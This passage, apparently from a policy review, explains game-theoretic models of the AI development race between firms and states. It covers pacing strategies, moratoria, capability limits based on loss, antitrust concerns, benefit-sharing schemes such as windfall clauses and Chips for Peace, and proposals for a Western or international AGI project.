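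When the risk is moderate, the game resembles the stag hunt. Both firms would rather pace, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only a short period of safety and loses its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its racing rival catches up, then races again, ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced all along. In the fierce rivalry above, firms could stay stuck racing at a hazard of 12% a year, even though pacing would be worth more than twice as much to both.

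When risk is high, even a short period of safety is worth more to the leader than its lead. The leader then gains by slowing for a while, even if its rival never does, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs, because firms give up less profit while they wait for it. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed in the example, pacing would beat racing at a hazard of 1.5%.

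A late start makes pacing much harder. With a hazard of 5%, firms that had raced together for more than about 3.6 years after passing the safety line would prefer to keep racing, even under the pacing strategy, because a pause would last as long as the race had, and they would face the hazard throughout with no growth in profits. If today's leading models are already well above the line, companies may have little selfish reason to stop, however dangerous the race is.

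Cooperation between firms may also fall short of what the public would want. Fudenberg and Koh find that if profits grow fast enough, there is an equilibrium in which the two firms take turns developing dangerously, and both prefer it to pacing.

### Why secret progress makes restraint harder

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay, during which a new model is invisible to the rival, earns nothing and poses no risk. A firm that abandons the slower pace can therefore go at full speed without being seen. By the time its rival finds out and responds, the rival is too far behind to catch up.

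At low risk, pacing fails however short the delay, and at high risk it can last however long the delay. At intermediate risk, it can last only if the delay is short enough. The formula gives the following limits for the mild and fierce rivalries.

| Yearly hazard | Longest delay, mild rivalry | Longest delay, fierce rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 12 months | Under 2 months |
| 3.2% | 2 years | 3 months |
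| 4% | 15 years | 17 months |

A delay of a few months matters most when rivalry is fierce and pacing is only slightly better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators. In the 2013 race model, by contrast, openness could increase the danger because teams choose only once, and a team that learns its rival is close can only take more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, and a firm that expects its rival to notice and respond has less reason to cheat.

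The model leaves out the danger from unreleased systems, such as the one that led OpenAI to delay training in September, even though much of the current worry is about AI that does research inside the companies. The firms in the model also know exactly where the safety line is, while two real companies that agreed to stay below it might disagree about whether they had crossed it.

### Two models of states

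Two papers on rivalry between governments seem to reach opposite conclusions. Abraham and colleagues, at RAND, suggest that incentives will favour acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate that are based on a shared understanding of the risks. Roussel and colleagues argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

In the RAND model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them builds AGI. That country gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, war and loss of control. A country that sticks to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, less than half, of building AGI.

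Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 60, or 12. In general, the gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If *c* is less than this gain, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is greater, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. The prisoner's dilemma in the RAND paper's title is therefore one of two possible results, and the paper doesn't estimate which applies.

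Roussel and colleagues also find that mutual restraint is stable if a catastrophe would be bad enough. In their model, if it would be worse still, each state pauses even when its rival races. The next table gives both thresholds for evenly matched states, calculated from their formulas and expressed as multiples of the value of a safe win.

| Situation | A mutual pause is stable | Each pauses even if the rival races |
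|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (0.7), little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the RAND model, no loss *c* is large enough to have this effect, because once one country accelerates, both suffer *c* in full. The other country gains no safety by holding back, and it gains 12 by accelerating too. In the moratorium model, a state that pauses while its rival races still has some chance of winning, and its victory would be safe. In the top row of the table, pausing reduces its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but also reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If a catastrophe is bad enough, the lower risk outweighs the lost chance of winning.

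The main disagreement is about what one country can achieve by stopping alone. RAND's assumption seems more accurate if a pause means a real halt, because a country that has stopped is unlikely to win, and its rival's project is as dangerous as before. The moratorium model fits a country that continues slowly and carefully. In that model, a "pause" removes all risk and still ends with one of the states building superintelligence, which makes it much more attractive than a ban. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, stopping alone reduces the danger only if the firm that stops is ahead, and only until its rival catches up.

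The papers also differ over how governments see the risk. Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see a loss of control as more damaging. They point to opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. Abraham and colleagues cite the American AI Action Plan as a sign of competitive pressure. Governments sacrifice little when they sign declarations or found institutes, so these steps are weak evidence that any government would give up a lead.

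An agreement that holds while AGI seems distant could collapse as it approaches. In RAND's repeated version of the game, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving each round, and countries earn smaller returns until it does. Suppose *c* is 8, so accelerating alone brings a net gain of 4 if AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10% a round, restraint has to earn only 0.44 more per round than acceleration to be worthwhile. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 4 more. If accelerating also brings higher returns before AGI arrives, as AI companies' sales suggest, *c* has to be even larger before countries hold back.

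### Agreed limits on capability

The heads of rival companies quickly endorsed Amodei's first pacing essay in September 2026. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Altman told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards.

If the risk is moderate, such statements can help, because a firm needs some reason to expect its rival to slow down. If the companies think the risk is low, the statements will not restrain them for long. The delayed launch is better evidence of restraint than the statements, because OpenAI gave something up by delaying.

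OpenAI made a more specific proposal at the end of November. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future.

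In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That would be fair if each company could raise its own limit whenever it liked. But a limit that rises only as safety improves is very close to the pacing strategy, so whether the criticism is fair depends on who judges that safety has improved.

The companies would also need a way to measure capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. He admits that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures is more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares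 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, he shortened the delay before rivals can see OpenAI's internal progress.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing his company's figures. He summarises Pachocki's proposal as one in which each company adopts common limits, based on loss and other measurements. It would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but finds several problems with this one:

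- Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability.
- Each company measures loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare their scores directly.
- A cap on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

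The effect of reinforcement learning may be large. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov finds that among models with downloadable weights and the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as at the frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else. Half speed was enough in the worked example only because safety also advanced at half speed.

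A better limit would probably combine loss with tests of the finished model. It would also need evaluators who could run the same tests at every company, since a company that measures itself on private data can't show its rivals that it has stayed within the limit.

### When restraint looks like a cartel

On 18 September 2026, six days after the leaders' statements, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They trace the alleged coordination to July, when employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs object to rivals substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability", which they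 call a "shortcut". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

The game theory gives some support to both sides. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm slows down because that is its best response to its rival, and neither has to promise anything. American antitrust law generally forbids agreements between competitors but allows a firm to watch its rivals and adjust. But economists use the same reasoning to explain how firms can keep prices high without ever meeting, because a firm that undercuts the others would be punished with a price war. Customers therefore have reason to be suspicious when competitors announce at the same time that they want to compete less.

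The companies disagree about whether they need government permission. Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between companies, or at least to allow them with a "narrow waiver". According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", though the government later backed the voluntary White House accord.

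Some steps towards pacing probably carry little legal risk. A company can delay its own model, admit outside evaluators or publish its loss curve, and let its rivals respond as they see fit. Pachocki and Kaplan did roughly this when they published their companies' figures. A waiver matters more for private exchanges about unreleased models and for a shared limit with a set date. These measures are also the most likely to keep a middling-risk race from restarting, because each company learns what the others are doing while it can still respond.

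Even a generous waiver would not bind a developer that stayed out of the talks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most capable AI that anyone has built. If American companies slowed down and a Chinese laboratory did not, the laboratory would eventually catch up and could push the frontier past the safety line by itself. The American companies would then have to decide whether to start racing again or offer the laboratory something to make it stop.

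## Sharing the benefits to stop a race

A laboratory that is about to catch up might agree to stop in return for a share of the winner's gains. The front-runner may also feel less pressure to rush, since it would still do reasonably well if it came second.

### What a share for the loser changes

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models the end of a race, when either of two players could deploy AGI at any moment. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) uses the same payoffs. The player who deploys first is the leader and pays an investment cost, *I*. The leader's AGI is safe with probability π. Safe AGI is worth *V*, and the follower gets a share *S* of that value. Unsafe AGI causes a disaster in which each player loses *D*.

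- The leader expects (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*.
- The follower expects *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The disaster term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better than waiting when *V* is greater than

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

The share counts twice because the leader loses whatever the follower gains. The table shows the results when *I* is 1 and π is 0.5.

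| Follower's share | Rushing beats waiting when *V* exceeds | Largest disaster cost for which this share is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 25% | 4 | 1 |
| 40% | 10 | 4 |
| 49.5% | 200 | 99 |

A share is "enough" if neither player wants to rush before deployment is worthwhile for both players together. Tan finds the necessary share is larger the worse a disaster would be, but never exceeds one half. With an equal split, neither player gains by going first, and each would rather let the other pay the investment cost. Tan thinks delaying too long is a safer mistake than rushing when rushing could be ruinous.

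Without sharing, the players may deploy AGI even when they expect to lose from doing so. Suppose *V* is 5 and *D* is 4. The leader expects to lose 0.5 and the follower 2, so each wants to lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If *D* doubles to 8, the leader expects to lose 2.5 and the follower 4. The advantage of going first is still 1.5, so the greater danger gives neither player a reason to wait. Tan infers that even a serious AI accident would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

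This result depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival immediately deploys a system that is just as dangerous. If waiting might instead delay all deployment by a year while safety improved, a larger potential disaster would be a reason to wait. The cancellation therefore applies to the last stage of a race between players who have given up hope of mutual restraint.

Sharing still helps in a model where fear does restrain developers. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each of three laboratories adds to the danger by going faster but bears only part of the extra risk. When the prize they compete for is half of what they all stand to gain, the race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the prize is a quarter of the total, the risk falls to 49%, and if speed has no effect on who gets the prize, it falls to 12%. Splitting the prize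 equally would have the same effect on laboratories that care only about their average winnings. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan chose the 75% starting risk. With a starting risk of 25%, making the prize independent of speed lowers the risk to about 10%.

Tan's formula may overstate how much the winner needs to give away, because it treats twice the wealth as twice as good. A country that mainly wants security and a comfortable life might value a tenth of an enormous prize almost as much as nine-tenths. A much smaller share than the formula implies could then remove most of that country's reason to race.

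But no share of the benefits will satisfy a developer that rushes because it thinks its rival is careless. Tan calculates that such a developer gains an extra *D* × (π of its own system − π of its rival's) by going first. Suppose it gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's 40%, and *D* is 10. The extra gain is 1, which covers the investment cost, so it would rush for any prize, even if its rival had promised an equal split. In this case, a worse disaster gives the developer more reason to rush. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic distrusted the leading developer of their day in much the same way. Evidence that a rival's system is safe would slow such people down more than an offer of money.

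### Promising the profits to good causes

A windfall clause is a firm's promise to give away part of any extreme profits it makes from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. A firm that thinks such profits are unlikely gives up little by signing.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the 2013 race model, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. Under the clause, part of the prize goes to good causes whoever wins, so each firm minds less if a rival wins. The effect depends on what the firms think of the causes, which Bova and colleagues measure with "donation enmity". This is 0 if a firm values the donation as much as keeping the money and 1 if it considers the donation as bad as a disaster.

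If the winner pledges a fraction τ of its prize and donation enmity is *d*, the clause multiplies the enmity between firms by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*). The table applies this formula to a race with a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.5 and donation enmity of 0.2.

| Share of the prize pledged | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
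| 50% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader more than doubles its expected payoff by pledging to give away about two-thirds of its prize. It keeps less if it wins safely, but its AI is much more likely to be safe. Once the pledge is large enough to make the AI fully safe, increasing it further only reduces the leader's payoff.

Bova and colleagues find that firms have the most reason to sign a clause when the race is most dangerous. Before anyone knows who is ahead, two firms in a moderately dangerous race would pledge the entire prize if donation enmity were below about 0.4. With five firms, their formula gives a limit of 0.67. That limit is above the enmity of 0.5 between the firms, so they would sign even if they would rather see a rival win than give the prize away. Once the leader is known, it will sign if donation enmity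 is at most 1/(1 + its current safety), which is 0.71 for a leader with safety of 0.4. A leader so far ahead that it is already fully safe has no reason to sign.

As designed, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This protects each firm from being the only one to give up its profits, but it lets a single firm block the deal. A firm that doesn't believe in the danger would probably refuse to sign, because the clause would seem to cost it money for nothing.

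The recipients also matter. Tan treats a windfall clause as a payment to the loser, which restrains a race far more than a donation to causes that neither player values. In Tan's example, the value at which players rush rises from 2 to 10 if 40% of the prize goes to the follower, but only to 3.3 if the same share goes to such causes. A clause meant to stop a race should therefore fund things that rivals care about.

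### Technology in return for restraint

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that many more countries might soon have nuclear weapons. Only nine have them today, though about 40 have been able to build them. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) partly credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian nuclear technology with countries that renounce the bomb. The first American and Soviet proposal did not offer this technology. Other countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear "haves" and "have-nots", and the superpowers added a promise to share it before the United Nations approved the treaty in June 1968.

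Stafford and Trager ask whether a leader in AI could make a similar bargain with a laggard. In their model, two states accumulate discoveries, any of which might produce transformative AI. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both start racing again.

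The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is testing new systems. Whether they accept depends on the gap between them. The responses below come from one example, in which the gap is measured in discoveries.

| Gap | Laggard | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share |
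| 2 | Accepts the bargain | Would share |
| 3 or more | Accepts the bargain | Prefers not to share |

Sharing the benefits can stop a race only when the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. A laggard that is only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, while a leader that is three ahead has too little to fear from a race to keep sharing the benefits.

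Sharing can therefore backfire. If the leader in this example gave away two old discoveries for each new one, the gap would shrink from 2 to 1, and the laggard would want to race. Bad luck can also make the laggard want to race in a version where it can't see the leader's discoveries and the leader hands over technology on a fixed schedule. If the leader makes no progress for a while, it runs out of things to share, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader is cheating.

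The gap matters less when today's AI is not very valuable, because a laggard that is far enough behind will drop out anyway or accept a deal. When today's AI is extremely valuable, a deal won't work whatever the gap, since both sides want to do their own research regardless of what happens in the race for transformative AI. This could be a serious obstacle to a deal between the leading AI companies, which already sell the systems they are racing to improve.

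Stafford and Trager's most surprising result is that a bargain can be easier to reach when losing is worse. If the harm from losing in the example falls from 4 to 1, the laggard will accept a bargain whatever the gap, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to share. Both then race for the value of ordinary AI. A promise to look after the loser might therefore undermine a bargain over technology, even though in Tan's model the same promise reduces the urge to rush.

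The leader could offer cash instead of technology, but cash, unlike technology, doesn't keep the laggard strong enough to punish a leader that breaks the deal. As the gap widens, the leader eventually has no need to pay. The laggard can foresee this and will start racing shortly before the payments stop. The leader can foresee that too, so it has a reason to stop paying even sooner, and by the same reasoning the deal can fail from the start. A single large payment doesn't help because the laggard could take it and race. Cash still works in some versions of the model, including a few where technology does not.

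That strength is also the main danger, as the nuclear case shows. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, but also evidence that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme. Some historians doubt that the United States saw the treaty as a trade. The help shared in an AI bargain may be harder to limit, because a model that helps with ordinary software also helps with AI research.

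Gan considers a more extreme arrangement, in which every laboratory immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each one's research brings the danger closer for all of them by the same amount. In Gan's model, the laboratories slow down as much as they would under a binding common rule, and the risk falls from 75% to 6%. But publishing late or keeping some research private would partly restore the race, and foreign rivals could also read the findings. Between complete secrecy and complete openness, a little more sharing may make the race safer, or it may make it more closely contested.

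### Chips for Peace

The leader can also offer technology to countries that were never likely to win the race. In *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the United States and its democratic allies would lead a group of states that make three commitments:

- **Safety regulation.** Each member makes developers in its territory meet common standards against catastrophic risks.
- **Benefit-sharing.** The members that gain most from advanced AI help the others to benefit, especially poorer countries.
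- **Nonproliferation.** Members stop outsiders from obtaining dangerous AI, for example through export controls on chips and stronger security for model weights.

The commitments support one another. Benefits compensate members for accepting regulation and export controls, and the controls stop outsiders from undercutting the members' rules. Members could choose among subsidised access to AI models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training and cash. A member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and software.

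O'Keefe thinks this threat would be credible because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to make advanced AI chips. O'Keefe admits that the analogy with nuclear fuel is imperfect, since most uses of AI chips are harmless. Under the plan, governments would also have to regulate their own national champions strictly, which they may be reluctant to do.

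Chips for Peace combines the two strategies. Its members would act as a coalition, but they would use their lead to decide who else could build advanced AI. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join or would face the group as a rival champion.

American policy proposals make this use of benefit-sharing more explicit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends using chips "as leverage to cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states". The think tank CNAS (2025) wants the United States to offer other countries useful AI applications, partly so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing power. Under its proposal, the United States would also keep helping Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates build data centres, with safeguards to prevent them from overtaking it.

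Many countries may accept such an offer. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. But joining a framework is much easier than giving up an AI programme, and countries that expect a reward for restraint have a reason to start a programme they can later offer to stop.

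A champion that wins allies in this way may make the race safer by reducing the number of competitors and securing its supply of chips. But the rival it left out may feel more threatened, and the added enmity could cancel the benefit of a longer lead. Also offering that rival a share would reduce this danger.

### Benefits without power

GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists technological self-determination among the reasons for sharing. This conflicts with CNAS's aim of using access to AI to reduce other countries' demand for their own computing power and so make them less independent.

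In a summary of the GovAI report, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three approaches: sharing resources, access and profits. These approaches give the recipient different amounts of power. A country with its own advanced chips can train models that the provider dislikes, at least until the chips become obsolete. A country that uses a model over the internet can be cut off by the provider at any time. A share of profits can pay for hospitals and pensions, but only if the winner keeps paying.

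None of these ways of sharing benefits gives the recipient a say over the most dangerous decisions. In Tan's model, a share of the benefits compensates the follower for coming second but leaves it exposed to the same disaster. Only power-sharing, such as a vote, a veto or joint control of the computers, would let the follower protect itself.

The difference also matters if the follower's main fear is domination. Tan assumes that the loser of a race between states would lose its sovereignty. A government that fears this would value 40% of the profits at less than 40% of the prize, because the winner could use the other 60% to take the money back. It might prefer a smaller payment with a guarantee that it could still defend itself.

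Power-sharing costs the champion more than benefit-sharing does. A partner with a veto can block a safety measure as easily as a reckless experiment, and one with a copy of the model can start its own race. Allies who mainly want cheap medicines and better software may settle for benefits. A rival that could plausibly win has much more to give up, and is unlikely to do so for anything less than power. (Proposals for a Western project and for a joint US–China laboratory divide votes, computing power and access in different ways.)

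### Would the winner keep its promise?

A promise to share restrains rivals only as far as they believe it. Suppose both players in Tan's example think there is a 50% chance that the winner will hand over the 40% it promised. The promise is then worth 20% to them, and they rush when *V* reaches 3.3 instead of 10. Even a 10% chance of a broken promise lowers the threshold to about 7.

Bova and colleagues find that firms that sign a windfall clause early would rarely want to leave it once they learned who was ahead. This is reassuring for the race itself, when the clause still makes everyone safer, but after a safe victory the clause only costs the winner money. In the earlier example with a 65% pledge, the winner could raise its payoff from 0.87 to 1 by keeping everything. If its rivals expected this, they would race as though there were no clause, and the leader's safety would fall back from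 1 to 0.4. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

OpenAI's history shows that a company may break a promise to share its windfall before the windfall arrives. When it restructured, OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns, which had worked rather like a windfall clause because profits above the cap were to go to its non-profit parent. No rival had made a matching promise, so this doesn't refute Bova and colleagues, but it shows how easily a company can drop a promise it made alone.

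A government that remained stronger than the winning company could make companies' promises firmer by enforcing the clause, or it could simply tax the profits. No court or tax office has that power over the United States or China. Kapelko proposes a way for laboratories to cooperate without such an enforcer. A voluntary "matchmaker" would help them share computing power and data, charge them for the danger that their cooperation adds, and spend the money on alignment research. Laboratories that cheated would lose access to future deals. This penalty could work while laboratories need one another, but it would mean little to one that had just won. Kapelko also shows that the scheme can fail if too much of the alignment research also makes AI more capable.

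Stafford and Trager's bargain avoids the problem by having the leader share technology with the laggard over time. The leader keeps sharing because the laggard could otherwise resume the race. But the laggard loses this protection when the leader reaches transformative AI. The leader doesn't share that last discovery, and the laggard suffers the consequences of losing from then on. The bargain therefore suits a laggard that wants useful technology better than it suits one that fears conquest.

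Tan recommends combining prize-sharing with verification. Inspections keep both sides calm while neither is close to AGI. Near the end of the race, however, they may reveal that one side is about to win, and the other may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. A guaranteed share of the benefits would give the loser less reason to do this, but the promise is hardest to believe at that point because the winner will soon not need anyone else.

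The leader could deposit part of the loser's share with an independent custodian before the race ends. Tan suggests that developers make a similar deposit before they deploy AGI, and lose it if they deploy without a safety certificate. The leader's deposit would have to come from its present wealth, however, which may be tiny compared with the prize, and a winner with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to seize it.

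Rivals would have more reason to trust an arrangement that gave them computers, model weights or other assets they could keep. But O'Keefe warns that a recipient could leave the agreement and use the assets to build dangerous AI. It would be safer to hand over things that protect the recipient but help little with AI research, such as vaccines or better defences for power grids and hospitals. These would still be useful if the winner broke its other promises, unless the winner's lead was large enough to overcome them.

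## A Western-led project with a temporary monopoly

A country that accepts a share of the benefits still has to trust whoever controls the AI, so it would be safer with a vote in the project itself. Some researchers therefore want the United States and its allies to build AGI together, in a project with a temporary monopoly on the most dangerous work. Such a project would first have to bring together the Western companies that now compete, and even that is controversial.

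### Merging the Western developers

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares a single Western developer with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It guesses that centralising is "probably net bad", but is more confident that nobody should be sure either way.

The clearest benefit of a merger is that Western companies would no longer race one another. But teams inside the merged project might still compete. Regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger, and if it works well, a merger may add little. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and try to win customers who want safe products.

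The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips would speed up its research, and a longer lead would let it slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than the West, or by blockading Taiwan to slow the Western project. The merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause at the crucial moment, even with a long lead.

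An invented example shows how much depends on China's response. It uses the 2013 race model, in which the leader's safety is limited by its lead over each rival divided by that rival's enmity. Three Western companies have capabilities of 1.0, 0.95 and 0.9, and enmity of 0.5 towards one another. China's best developer has a capability of 0.7. A merger raises the Western capability to 1.1.

| Arrangement | Lead over China | China's enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
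|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western companies race one another | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Rules end the race between them | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| They merge and China does not respond | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| They merge, China closes the gap to 0.3 and feels more threatened | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 70% |

With these numbers, a merger is always better than an unregulated race. It is better than effective regulation only if China's response is weak. The second row favors regulation by assuming that the rules work perfectly. Forethought lists the failure of regulation among the main ways its conclusion could be wrong.

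### Power and secrecy in a single project

Forethought reaches this verdict mainly because a monopoly would concentrate power. A monopolist has no competitors with the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. Without rivals who could win over its customers, it would also have less reason to sell its best models, and could keep them for itself and leave everyone else far behind. It would probably work more closely with the government too, because a president can supervise one project more easily than five.

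Together, these changes make a coup easier. A small group with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to take over the state. Someone could also give the AI a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve a particular person), and fewer outsiders could detect it.

Good design could reduce the danger. The project could train the underlying models and let many companies adapt and sell them, and the law could stop it from lobbying or buying media companies. But the project's managers might ignore these rules once they were powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors can't escape competition so easily.

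Merging the companies into a single project could make information security better or worse. A single project has fewer systems to defend and can call on the government's best security staff. It is also a more valuable target, so thieves would attack it sooner and harder. If it were large enough, it might employ more people and occupy more buildings than the separate companies together, which would give spies more ways in. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to keep trying and would have even more reason to.

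Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which it says is lower than many estimates. This helps explain why it worries so much about coups. Someone who thought misalignment was much more likely and expected regulation to fail could accept most of the analysis and still favour a merger.

Rising training costs favour fewer projects, and some people support a merger because they think it will happen anyway. But if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both survive. Governments can also supervise several companies through contracts. To keep the leader from pulling too far ahead, governments could require it to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one.

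### Bringing in allies

Allies might make a single project less dangerous by watching one another. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the American government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. It would resemble the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared the costs and received different levels of access according to what they paid. (That programme, Belfield admits, is notorious for delays and overspending.)

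The partnership would begin by training one frontier model as an example of good practice, and would build a larger computing cluster after each successful stage. Later it would absorb other projects without banning them, by getting the newest chips first and passing them to companies when it had finished with them. The number of frontier projects would fall from perhaps four to perhaps one.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, and they depend on how much the allies can restrain the United States. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions after consulting the others, who could withdraw if they objected.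 The threat to withdraw is strongest while the project needs their chips and money. By the time AGI is close, the United States may have most of what it needs from them.

### Forethought's international design

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tries to give allies more than the right to complain. It sets out five aims, in roughly descending order of importance:

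1. The project must be politically feasible.
2. It should have at least a short monopoly on developing AGI.
3. No single country should end up in control of superintelligence.
4. Countries outside the project should benefit from it, so that they have less reason to steal its models, cut corners or threaten war.
5. It should avoid making major decisions permanent.

The monopoly is meant to give the project more time during an intelligence explosion. With no rival close behind, the project could pause for a few months at a time, develop less dangerous uses of AI first, and ban some uses altogether. A pause would be especially valuable at that stage because AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves. The project's models would also be easier to protect.

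To get far enough ahead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in return for more control over when development stops and starts. That is a bad trade if the project is certain to speed up development but might not pause it later. A government that had spent a trillion dollars on its lead might be reluctant to use it up by pausing.

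### Who joins and who decides

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they are essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, so that China could join more easily later. Other countries and very large companies could buy in as ordinary members.

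The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries "in good standing", including those that stayed out of the project but obeyed its limits, would share a reserved 10%, half divided equally and half by population. Ordinary members could buy the remaining 23%.

Votes are allocated by equity, and most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could usually decide alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) justifies this by arguing that most of the benefits of an international project come from giving other countries real influence over a few decisions. These decisions, which include which company builds the AI, what principles it must follow, and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

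The second condition matters because companies can own equity but can't vote. If only voting equity counts, the American share depends on who else holds it.

| Who has votes | American share |
|---|---|
| The founders only | 78% |
| The founders, plus countries sharing the reserved 10% | 68% |
| The founders, plus countries that buy the whole 23% | 58% |
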